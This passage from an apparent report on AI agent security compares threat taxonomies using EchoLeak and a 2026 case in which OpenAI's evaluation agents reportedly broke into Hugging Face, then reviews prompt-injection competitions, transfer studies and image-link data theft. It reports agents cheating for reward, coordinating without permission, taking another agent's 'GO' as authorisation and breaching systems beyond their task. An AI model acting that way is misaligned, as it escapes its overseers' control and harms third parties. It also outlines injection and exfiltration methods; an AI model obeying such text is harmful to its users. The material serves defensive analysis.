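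The speed has some drawbacks. In the June 2026 entry on using stolen login cookies, the link for stealing them leads to AML.T0103, which is launching an agent, instead of AML.T0113. D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of countermeasures, is also behind. It has nothing linked to tool poisoning yet and invites contributions, according to MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*.

A few weeks' delay is tolerable for a catalogue. The longer delay usually comes earlier, before anyone outside the victim's company hears about the attack. If Priya's employer tells nobody, MITRE can't add anything from her case.

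## Two incidents classified under all four schemes

Priya's case is hypothetical, and a real company in her employer's position might well not disclose such an incident. Two other cases are public in enough detail to test the schemes on. In 2025, researchers showed that one crafted email could extract company data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an attack known as EchoLeak. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. All four schemes were designed with attacks like EchoLeak in mind, but the Hugging Face breach had no human attacker and is hard to classify under two of them.

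### EchoLeak

Copilot answers questions by searching the user's mail and files and adding whatever looks relevant to the model's input, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could exploit this. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes the sequence:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for the model.
2. Copilot later retrieves the email as background for another task.
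3. The instructions make Copilot search the data this employee may open and put sensitive information in its reply.
4. The information leaves in requests to web addresses that the attacker controls. The employee never opens the email or clicks a link.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack chained together several bypasses of Microsoft's defences. It first evaded the prompt injection detector, and it also got past the software that removes suspicious links and the rules on which sites a page may load content from.

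Priya's assistant sent an email, which an approval step could have caught. Copilot only wrote a reply, and the software around it made the request that carried the data out, so a company that had forbidden Copilot to send anything would still have been exposed.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, according to Willison, who regards it as a variant of a data theft already seen in a dozen products. Checkmarx reports that Microsoft fixed it and assigned it CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. MITRE notes that there is no evidence of anyone exploiting it in the wild and classes the case as an exercise, while Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. Both descriptions are fair, since the researchers attacked a product in everyday use but no victim has come to light. Even so, analysts counting incidents would disagree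 on whether to include EchoLeak.

The table gives the labels that fit best by definition. MITRE's own breakdown of the attack may use different steps.

| Scheme | Closest labels | What a defender would learn |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack. In the list for language-model applications: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and improper output handling | Limit what the assistant can reach once it has read outside text, and check its replies before other software acts on them |
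| NIST | NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection, as a privacy compromise through resource control | A login won't keep the attacker out, because they only need to place text where Copilot will read it |
| CoSAI | Prompt injection and sensitive data disclosure on the Risk Map | Which controls are Microsoft's job and which are the customer's |
| MITRE ATLAS | Case study AML.CS0059. Likely steps: AML.T0093, AML.T0051.001, AML.T0085.000 and AML.T0077 | Where in the sequence to block the attack or look for traces of it |

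Under all four schemes, the attack starts when the model treats an outsider's text as instructions. A buyer could therefore use any of the four vocabularies to ask Microsoft about the weakness, and the question would be roughly the same.

The schemes differ more on how the data got out. The Agentic Top 10 has no separate category for a reply that leaks data when a program displays it. OWASP's other list covers that step under improper output handling. A security team that worked only from the agentic list could restrict Copilot's tools and never look at how its replies are displayed. ATLAS is more helpful because AML.T0077 covers exactly this kind of leak.

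ATLAS is also ambiguous about the previous step, data collection. It has one entry for collecting data from RAG databases and another for collecting it through an agent's tools. The correct entry for Copilot's search depends on how Microsoft built it, which outsiders can only guess.

CoSAI's MCP catalogue has an entry that matches the fault in EchoLeak: T4, the failure to keep data and instructions apart. But the catalogue covers only MCP, and the public accounts of EchoLeak don't indicate that Copilot used MCP to fetch the email. CoSAI's division of responsibility is more useful. Microsoft ran both the application and the platform, so it was responsible for nearly all of the repair. A customer could have reduced the damage beforehand by limiting which files Copilot could search.

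None of these labels would help someone find all the accounts of the flaw. Aim Labs called it an "LLM Scope Violation", according to Checkmarx. Microsoft calls the underlying attack XPIA, for cross-prompt injection attack. The CVE number connects the accounts, and both MITRE and Reddy and Gujral cite it. MITRE was also slow to add this case to ATLAS. It dates the exercise to May 2025 and added the case study on 30 June 2026.

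### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It meant them to work in isolation, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and then Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and gained credentials for its messaging platform. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

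The agents were mostly trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the breach. Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the answer they needed, because they wrongly believed that the grading software would require more.

OpenAI describes the result as dangerous actions "that no human directed". It attributes them to four patterns of misaligned behaviour: cheating to get a reward, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents.

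According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face released a 23-page report on the breach in late July, with contributions from OpenAI; OpenAI's own update the same week had seven bullet points. OpenAI's full technical report followed on 26 August, together with an independent investigation by the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's cooperation and said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

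| Scheme | Closest labels | What a defender would learn |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | ASI10 Rogue Agents, with T13 and one of the two definitions of T7. ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse for the use of other people's credentials | An agent can leave its limits without an attacker, so someone must be able to notice and stop it |
| NIST | Nothing in the 2025 attack taxonomy. "Control incident" in the October 2026 practices | Preserve the evidence, shut the activity down, contact those affected and check containment before restarting |
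| CoSAI | "Rogue actions" on the Risk Map, but nothing in the MCP catalogue. The August guidance on agents as insider threats also applies | Let the operating system enforce limits, because written instructions may not hold |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for the steps of the intrusion, but no entry for its cause | What the intrusion looked like to Hugging Face |

OWASP's ASI10 is the best single label. felipepenha's summary of the Top 10 defines it as loss of control or emergent unsafe behaviour that takes an agent outside its guardrails or design, which does not require an attacker. ASI07, on communication between agents, fits less well than it appears to, because it covers attackers who forge, alter or replay messages on a channel that the agents are allowed to use. In this case the messages were genuine, but the agents weren't supposed to be exchanging them.

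CoSAI's "rogue actions" risk came from the map that Google donated and covers both accidental and malicious actions. The breach fits this category, but the category is broad and would also cover an assistant that deletes the wrong calendar entry.

### When nobody is attacking

NIST chose to limit its taxonomy to attacks on AI systems, so it has no category for the breach. The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA partly fill this gap, but one detail is hard to classify even with both documents. An agent noted in its written reasoning that the task did not extend to Hugging Face's real systems, so it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on.

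That message worked much like an indirect prompt injection, since text from a source with no authority changed what an agent did. But NISTAML.015 requires an attacker, and the three agencies say that prompt injection can't be the primary cause of a control incident. The breach as a whole still counts as a control incident, because both agents were OpenAI's and no person had directed either of them. An investigator who had only the log of the agent that paused could easily have concluded that it wasn't one.

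ATLAS's tactics and case studies both assume an attacker. The security company Deepwatch tried to classify the breach under ATLAS anyway. It entered "Autonomous OpenAI Evaluation Agent" in the field for the group behind an attack and mapped the method of entry to AML.T0010, a supply chain compromise.

This is a sensible way for Hugging Face to describe the event. Its staff had to find an intruder, remove it and replace the stolen credentials, and most of that work would have been the same if the intruder had been a criminal gang. They could use the mapping to search their logs and compare the case with other break-ins.

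For OpenAI the mapping is much less useful, because the adversary was the company's own experiment. OpenAI's remedies included training models to distrust unauthorised instructions and rewarding them for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. A catalogue of ways to keep attackers out would not have led anyone to those rewards. MITRE's division of cases into incidents and exercises doesn't help much either, because the breach started as an exercise and became an incident.

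Hugging Face also has no role in CoSAI's responsibility framework, and OpenAI held nearly all of the roles. The framework and the threat lists contain few measures for a bystander like Hugging Face beyond ordinary security.

Some people would reject all of these labels. The security company Recorded Future published its view under the title *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, and OpenAI's account gives this some support. One of OpenAI's teams had seen early signs of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the first security response in July didn't know how significant those signs were. The four schemes contain plenty of advice on monitoring agents but have no threat category for a warning that reaches the wrong people. This failure may have been the easiest part of the chain to fix.

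Jacob Krell of the consultancy Suzu Labs makes a related complaint about CVE. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that when a model uses access it shouldn't have, there is no patch to issue and no identifier to publish. He is partly right, because no CVE number covers a model's readiness to look for software flaws when it is stuck on a task. But the flaws the agents exploited were ordinary ones, which suppliers can patch and number.

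### Translating between the schemes

The two cases suggest a rough mapping, again by definition. The CoSAI numbers come from its MCP catalogue unless the table says otherwise.

| What happened | OWASP | NIST | CoSAI | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in an email or web page steers the agent | ASI01, T6 | NISTAML.015 | T4, or prompt injection on the Risk Map | AML.T0051.001 |
| A tool's description contains hidden instructions | ASI04, T17 | NISTAML.015 | T4 | AML.T0110 |
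| Data leaves through the agent's own tools | ASI02, T2 | A privacy compromise, with no number for this step | T5 | AML.T0086 |
| An agent breaks its limits with no attacker | ASI10, T13 | "Control incident", outside the taxonomy | "Rogue actions" on the Risk Map | No entry for the cause |

Converting OWASP labels to NIST numbers works better than converting them back. A hijacked goal and a poisoned tool have separate OWASP labels, but both can be converted to NISTAML.015. Someone who starts with NISTAML.015 has to read the original report to find out which of the two it was.

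The numbers are also easy to confuse because OWASP and CoSAI both label threats with a T followed by a digit. "T4" means resource overload in OWASP's scheme and a confusion of data with instructions in CoSAI's. A security officer who receives a one-line warning about "a T4 in the mail assistant" might prepare for a system outage when the danger is data theft. Writing out the name of the threat and its scheme would prevent this, but people in a hurry often use only the code.

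### Scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats

A March 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues ranked 16 frameworks by coverage. OWASP's agentic work came first with 65.3%, while ATLAS scored 52.8% and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 48.7%. The NIST score applies to its general guide to managing AI risk, not to its attack taxonomy or its newer work on agents.

Nguyen and colleagues work for Crew Scaler, an organisation that was applying for charitable status, and wrote their study in reply to NIST's request for information. A generative model proposed the initial list of 193 threats from 86 chapters that the team had compiled on multi-agent systems. One professional with an Nvidia certification in agentic AI did the first expert review. The same team then scored each framework against every threat on a three-point scale.

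The prompts also required the model to explain how each threat differs from those already documented for single AI systems. This was meant to avoid repeating findings in NIST's publications, and the study names both the attack taxonomy and the AI Risk Management Framework. This is a reasonable way to look for new threats but a poor basis for comparing frameworks, because the study then measures NIST's coverage on a set of threats that excludes much of what NIST covers well.

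The percentages need care too. They probably don't mean that OWASP covers 65.3% of the threats, because the same study found that no framework covers most of the threats in any category. Both statements can be true if the marks run from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average mark divided by 3:

coverage = average mark ÷ 3

On that reading, OWASP's average mark is about 1.96, just below the study's expected minimum of 2. A framework that covered none of the threats would still score 33%. If the scale started at zero, OWASP would score about 48%, ATLAS 29% and NIST's framework 23%. The order would stay the same, but all three scores would be lower and the gaps between them wider.

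In the study, the frameworks scored lowest on the unpredictability of agents, averaging 1.231, and on data leakage, averaging 1.340. Five threats had no coverage in any framework. OWASP ranks first for design, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office ranks first for development and operation, so a team that already runs agents might do better to start with the toolkit.

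Still, a high coverage score does not make a framework useful. Every threat counts equally in the score, however likely or harmful it is. A framework can also score well by mentioning many threats briefly, which does little to help a defender stop any one of them. ATLAS scored 12.5 points below OWASP but is more useful to an investigator with Copilot's logs, because it breaks EchoLeak into steps and has an entry for how the data left.

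A fairer test would give defenders the same incident but different frameworks, then measure how quickly they find the cause and whether their fix holds. This would take longer and cost more than scoring documents, but it would measure what people who use this advice care about.

### Threats on paper and threats tested on agents

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, September 2026) separates threats that researchers have only described from those they have demonstrated on working agents. It reviews 66 studies from 2022 to 2026. Of these, 22 attacked real agents and released code, prompts, data or test scripts that others can inspect. The paper also examines 11 benchmarks, ten of which come from studies in that group of 22, so the two sets of evidence overlap heavily.

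Most of the demonstrated attacks target an agent's prompts and reasoning, its memory or its tools, and most of the agents work alone. There is much less evidence on large groups of agents, attacks that persist or develop over a long time, and attacks that work through the people who use agents. Baek and colleagues stress that this describes the studies they selected. Every study had to release something publicly, so a company's private tests would not be included.

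EchoLeak involved one assistant, one email and one leak, a kind of attack that researchers have tested well. Defenders can find experiments on similar attacks and on how defences held up, although Baek and colleagues complain that the studies use different measures and seldom test defences against attackers who adapt. There is far less public research on attacks like the Hugging Face breach, which involved many agents over several days, but that would have been a poor reason to ignore the risk.

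Baek and colleagues also have a sensible way to handle overlapping labels. They describe each threat along four dimensions: the part of the system it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates, and the kind of agent it has been tested on. A threat can have several labels in each dimension, so EchoLeak wouldn't need a single correct category. It crosses the boundary between outside content and the model, affects the model's reasoning, and violates confidentiality. But such records are harder to count and, unlike ATLAS, don't preserve the order of events.

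### More schemes for the same job

A competing framework from Cisco, by Chang and colleagues, has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, plus 25 categories of harmful content. Cisco argues that companies face a fragmented set of guides and need a unified one. Its framework puts each technique under a single objective, though Cisco accepts that one technique often serves several. Because the objectives are an attacker's goals, the Hugging Face breach would be awkward to classify there too.

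The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes MAESTRO, a threat-modelling method that divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the wider ecosystem of agents. Ant Group's security lab published another taxonomy, of 185 risk variants, in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026). The taxonomy is the basis for a filter that inspects one message at a time.

Ant Group published a mapping from its taxonomy to three OWASP lists, and more authors should do the same. The taxonomy covers eight of the ten risks in the 2025 list for language-model applications, eight of the 17 agent threats and six of the ten agentic categories. The lab explains that the missing items mostly need more than one message to detect, as with cascading failures, or concern how a company runs its systems. A buyer can see from the mapping that the filter is no defence against a breach like the one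 at Hugging Face, which might not have been clear from the figure of 185 variants alone.

### One vocabulary or several

Security staff have to learn each additional scheme, suppliers have to answer the same question in several forms, and someone has to update the mappings whenever a list changes. This is hardest for small companies. Priya's security officer, for example, has no colleague to do this for her. Additional schemes also make shared reports harder to search. A warning filed under "goal hijack" won't reach someone who searches for NISTAML.015 unless the database records that the two overlap.

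Even so, a single scheme would probably be a mistake. The officer needs to know what failed, how the attacker did it and who has to fix it, and a list organised around one of these questions is less useful for the others. Under ATLAS alone, the Hugging Face breach would look like an ordinary break-in with an unusual culprit, and under NIST's attack taxonomy alone it would not appear at all.

In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) show how a company can use several lists together. They point out that the lists describe classes of problem but not what a company's own agent puts at risk. Their method therefore starts with what the company could lose and works backwards to how that might happen, using attack techniques from OWASP, MITRE, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and Cisco.

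They test it on a developer who uses the open-source agent OpenClaw to help run a booking service. A malicious customer sends a support email with hidden instructions, hoping to obtain other customers' records. The attack needs two things to succeed: the email must steer the agent, and the data must get out. For each of these, the method takes the attacker's easiest route. It then uses the lower of the two likelihoods, because the attack fails if either part fails:

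risk = lower of the two likelihoods × impact

Each factor is rated from 1 to 3, and the default set-up scores 3 × 3 = 9, the maximum. Cutting the agent's command line off from the network leaves the score at 9, because the agent can still send email or put data in an image address that the chat program fetches automatically, much as in EchoLeak. If the developer adds a list of approved recipients and removes suspicious addresses from replies, the likelihood of data getting out drops to 1 and the risk to 3. The likelihood of the email steering the agent stays high throughout, because reading customers' email is the agent's job.

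The ratings are expert judgements, so the exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight. But the method shows why two controls reduced the risk and a third didn't, which a category name can't do. It also covers failures without an attacker. In another scenario, the developer makes a routine request and the agent writes a database command without the condition that limits it to certain records, which corrupts customers' bookings. Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of such a mistake instead of an attacker's skill, and find that giving the agent read-only access to the database lowers the risk from 6 to 3.

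This suggests that several vocabularies are tolerable if they come with published mappings and investigators don't rely on labels alone. Mappings can only link existing categories, so an incident report should begin with the product and its version, the text the agent read, the actions it took and whether any person directed them. The labels can follow, each with its scheme and edition. If MITRE later creates an entry for agents that act without an attacker, someone could reclassify the Hugging Face breach from such a report without asking OpenAI what happened.

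## How far an attack on one agent works on others

A detailed incident report helps other companies only if the attack could also work on their agents. If the white paragraph fools only the assistant that Priya's employer bought, hardly anyone besides the assistant's supplier needs to hear about it, but if it fools most assistants, other companies stay exposed for as long as her employer keeps quiet. Evidence on how widely attacks work comes from a government experiment, a large public competition, several tests from 2026, and the history of one trick for stealing data through images, which researchers published in 2023 and kept finding in new products.

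### From 11% to 81%

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, compares known attacks with new ones on the same agent. The agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long out of date but was one of the best models at resisting hijacking at the time.

CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test environment from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank. In each test, the agent gets an ordinary task, and the data it reads contains text meant to make it do a different task for an attacker. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the agent completes the attacker's task.

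The strongest known attack succeeded in 11% of tests. CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the workspace tasks and scored them on tasks they had set aside, so an attack couldn't do well just by fitting the examples. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of tests. The new attacks, written for the workspace, also worked in the other three environments.

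A company that had tested its agent only with the known attacks would have underestimated the danger by a factor of about seven. This is good evidence that a shared list of attacks becomes outdated. But the experiment tested a single model, so it can't show whether the same text would have worked on another supplier's assistant. Known attacks can also still be useful to developers. The October version of Sonnet resisted them much better than the previous version did. CAISI doesn't explain the improvement, but developers can train a model on attacks they know about, so published attacks probably contributed.

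CAISI also measured what happens when an attacker keeps trying. It took five attacker's tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and then demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, the rate should have risen much further:

chance of 25 failures in a row = 0.43^25, or less than one in a billion

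So chance alone doesn't explain the remaining failures. The agent seems to have resisted some of the attacks nearly every time, and CAISI found large differences between the five tasks. A stranger who emailed Priya's assistant every morning for a month would have a better chance of success than one who tried once, but a smaller chance than simple arithmetic would predict.

### A competition against 13 models

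A competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, makes it easier to judge whether an attack on one supplier's model also works on another's. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it, and CAISI helped with the analysis. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes. They made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against each model.

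One of the 41 scenarios resembles Priya's case. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply. Under that rule, an attack would have counted as a failure if the agent had sent the payroll file and then mentioned it to Priya.

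The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A company whose agent reads thousands of outside messages should probably give more weight to the count by scenario, since an attacker who finds one working text can send it to many people.

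Neither figure predicts how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. The participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger, which a stranger writing to Priya would have to guess. The organisers also asked suppliers to turn off any extra filters around their models. But each attack had only one turn to work, so the competition did not measure attacks that build up over several exchanges.

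Buying a more capable model would not have been a reliable defence. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with models' scores on a test of graduate-level science and found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation (r = −0.31). How the supplier trained its models seemed to matter more.

### Attacks on strong models carry over best

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model each attack had originally worked against.

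| Model the attack first beat | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | More than 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked about as well on other companies' models as they did when repeated on Opus. Attacks that had beaten Qwen, one of the weaker models, were almost useless against the strongest. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to get past strong safety training, an attack has to exploit some basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. Simpler tricks work on weak models, but strong models have learned to ignore them.

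Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and the results may exaggerate how well attacks generally carry over between models, because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model before trying it on another. Still, the range is wide enough to matter for Priya's employer, because if its assistant runs on one of the stronger models, the white paragraph would probably work on many of its competitors' assistants too.

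A few attacks worked across scenarios and models with hardly any changes. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical texts that told the model it was inside a simulation, like the "holodeck" in Star Trek, and gave it a fake control panel. These texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A good description of the method could have given the makers of those models something to test.

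Two papers on automated attacks appear to disagree about whether attacks transfer between models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that attacks developed with full access to the internals of open-source models did not transfer to frontier models. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that an attacker model trained against one frontier model also succeeded against others it had not trained on, including GPT-6-Luna.

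The difference probably comes largely from which model the attacks were first developed against. As in the competition, attacks carried over from a strong model but not from weaker ones. The two studies also transferred different things. *Climbing the Hill* reused a program that had learned to write attacks, so blocking the exact wording of one attack would do little to help a defender. Likewise, the open-source experiments suggest that an attack's meaning matters more than its exact characters. A company that shares an attack should therefore explain why it works, as well as supplying the text.

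### Who received the attacks

Gray Swan gave each participating AI company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It gave the full set to the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. CAISI will use the data to improve its own security measurements, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Gray Swan publicly released the test software and only 95 attacks, which targeted Qwen and had not worked on any closed model. Outsiders can ask for an evaluation on the full benchmark.

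The makers of weaker models would learn most from attacks on stronger ones, but they don't get those attacks under the sharing rules. Amazon helped design the scenarios, and 51% of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues repeated succeeded against its Nova 1 Premier. Amazon would get the attacks on Nova and on open-weight models, but not the 44 that beat Opus 4.5, although these worked at least 44% of the time on every other model. Caution about sharing is understandable, because criminals could use the same texts.

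The public data is of little help to a company that only uses agents. Priya's security officer could run the 95 Qwen attacks on the mail assistant, but Gray Swan released those attacks because they don't work on the better models, so it would mean very little if the assistant resisted them. The paper gives only general descriptions of the attacks that work on many models.

### Old attacks and new attackers in 2026

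Gray Swan held further rounds of the competition up to August 2026 and relaunched it in October with $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). The newer tests show that many models now resist well-known attacks, but attackers who adapt still succeed.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, compares 11 models on AgentDojo's standard attack, a message that pretends to come from the user. Each model ran in Reflection's own agent software. The attack never succeeded against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Kimi K3, but it succeeded in 3.1% of tests against Reflection's Beam, 32.5% against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 43.4% against Inkling 1T. AgentDojo has been public since 2024, so the developers of these models could have tested for this attack.

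Reflection then added a short instruction telling the agent to treat everything its tools return as data and to take orders only from the user. The success rate on Inkling fell from 43.4% to 1.1%, and the model completed as many ordinary tasks as before. Eight of the other models also became harder to hijack, and the remaining two were already at zero. Defences can evidently carry over between models too, at least against an attack that doesn't change. Reflection notes that this test doesn't measure attackers who adapt. When Gray Swan ran an automated attacker called Shade against Beam, with up to 200 attempts per scenario, few attempts succeeded, but at least one did in most scenarios.

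Anthropic reports a larger difference in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the model's safety tests. Gray Swan tested the same models on the same 40 coding scenarios with an older version of Shade and a newer, stronger one that had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Claude Opus 5, the older version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the newer one in 90.93%. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt rose from 27 to all 40.

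This is much the same lesson as CAISI's from 2025, on a far newer model. The conditions favoured the attacker, because Shade trained on the scenarios it was tested on and had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic had also turned off its probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. With the probes on, only 18.21% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

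In the test with the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 resisted every attack it handled directly. But 56.87% of attempts still succeeded, because Anthropic's safety classifiers had passed many requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. The model name on the product did not show which model was processing the attacker's text, so an incident report should list every model involved.

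Attacks found on one model also remain useful against others. Anthropic reports results for 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan picked from the 2026 competitions because they transferred well. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. These are Anthropic's figures for its rivals' models, which may have had different safeguards switched on. Most suppliers could still learn a good deal from attacks that others have already found.

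### One image link, many products

Most of the attacks in the competition were secret, but the image-link technique was public from the start, so its history gives some idea of how companies respond to a published warning.

Many chat products turn formatting codes in a model's reply into links and images. An attacker can write text that instructs the model to include an image from the attacker's website and to add private data to the end of the image's web address. The product requests that address automatically, so the attacker's server records the data without anyone clicking on anything. The image can be a single pixel, so the user may see nothing unusual.

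- In April 2023 Roman Samoilenko demonstrated the technique on ChatGPT, according to Willison (2023), in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*.
- That same month, someone reported the flaw in Microsoft's Bing Chat. Microsoft fixed it on 15 June, about ten weeks later, according to Embrace the Red's *Bing Chat*. Embrace the Red is the blog of the security researcher Johann Rehberger.
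- Anthropic dealt with the same flaw in Claude in 2023, as Embrace the Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* describes.
- In December 2023 OpenAI introduced a check on whether an image was safe before ChatGPT loaded it, according to Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*.
- In June 2024 the flaw turned up in GitHub's coding assistant. GitHub stopped it from loading images from untrusted sites, according to Willison, in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, who lists Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM among the earlier cases.
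- In August 2024 Rehberger showed that one malicious file among a set of employee reviews could make Google AI Studio leak all of them, as Willison (2024), in *Google AI Studio data exfiltration demo*, reports.
- EchoLeak, which Microsoft learned of in January 2025, used automatically loaded content in Microsoft 365 Copilot.
- In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another theft through an image in Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*.

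This history is good evidence that companies can use lessons from one product to protect another. The technique barely changed, so a company that read about its use against ChatGPT in April 2023 could have checked its own product the same day. But the history gives little reason to think secrecy was the problem, because Rehberger and Willison kept publishing the details.

OpenAI had known about the flaw for months and had decided that it "won't fix" it, according to Embrace the Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*. The same post describes a variant that Microsoft had to fix in another product after repairing Bing Chat. The assistant from GitHub, which Microsoft also owns, had the flaw a year after the Bing repair. Telling other companies about a flaw is unlikely to be enough if the teams within one company don't all learn about it.

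The problem is difficult partly because the safest fix removes something users want. Google solved it in one of its cloud products by no longer displaying links and images, which Embrace the Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* calls probably the best fix for security. OpenAI tried to keep images and check each one, but ChatGPT still loaded some from arbitrary sites, according to Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. OpenAI also kept the exact rules hidden, so outsiders couldn't tell what the check would miss.

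A list of approved sites is a reasonable compromise, but SearchLeak got round one. Microsoft's product allowed requests to Bing, and Bing's image search would fetch any address it received, including the attacker's. The browser also displayed the image before the software that cleans up replies had finished. These details are worth sharing quickly, because any company with a list of approved sites can check whether a site on it will fetch other addresses on request. Nobody would have known to look for that from the general warning about image links, which was three years old by then.

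A standard would probably have done more than an exchange to stop the simpler cases. Buyers could have required that a chat product never load an image from an unapproved address, and a tester could have checked this in minutes. In practice, bloggers did much of the tracking. Willison created a blog tag to collect the cases, but no supplier had to read them before releasing a product.

### Does missing exchange slow defence?

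To answer this directly, researchers would have to give one group of developers the attacks found on other companies' agents, withhold them from a similar group, and then test both groups' agents with new attacks. None of the experiments described above does this. Gray Swan is well placed to try because it already holds the data and runs new competitions. It could give some developers the attacks that beat a rival's strongest model and see whether their agents resisted attacks better in the next round.

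*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH used two automated tools to attack the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks they had not seen. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11. The experiment did not involve any exchange of attacks between companies.

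The researchers used only 40 tasks, and chose ones on which the unprotected model was known to be weak. But the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the three other set-ups they tried. They attribute this to the attack tools rewording the same few tricks, which taught the model to resist little else. They then built a system that rewards an attack tool for finding techniques it hasn't used before. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still beat the models trained this way in up to 10% of the same 40 tasks.

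If this holds for larger models, an exchange that measures its success by the number of attacks shared could do very little good. A thousand variants of the white paragraph would be less useful to a developer than ten attacks that work for different reasons. A taxonomy could also help an exchange if its categories were fine enough to separate one trick from another, but NIST's would put all of these attacks under the same number, NISTAML.015.

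Even a very good exchange would not fix the basic weakness, which is that models read instructions and data as one run of text. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams exploited this flaw in July 2026 to break AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Developers can repair each route as they hear of it, but attackers can look for another as long as the flaw remains. Dziemian and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the competition. In addition to training better models, they want developers to limit what agents can do and to keep outside text from controlling an agent's actions.

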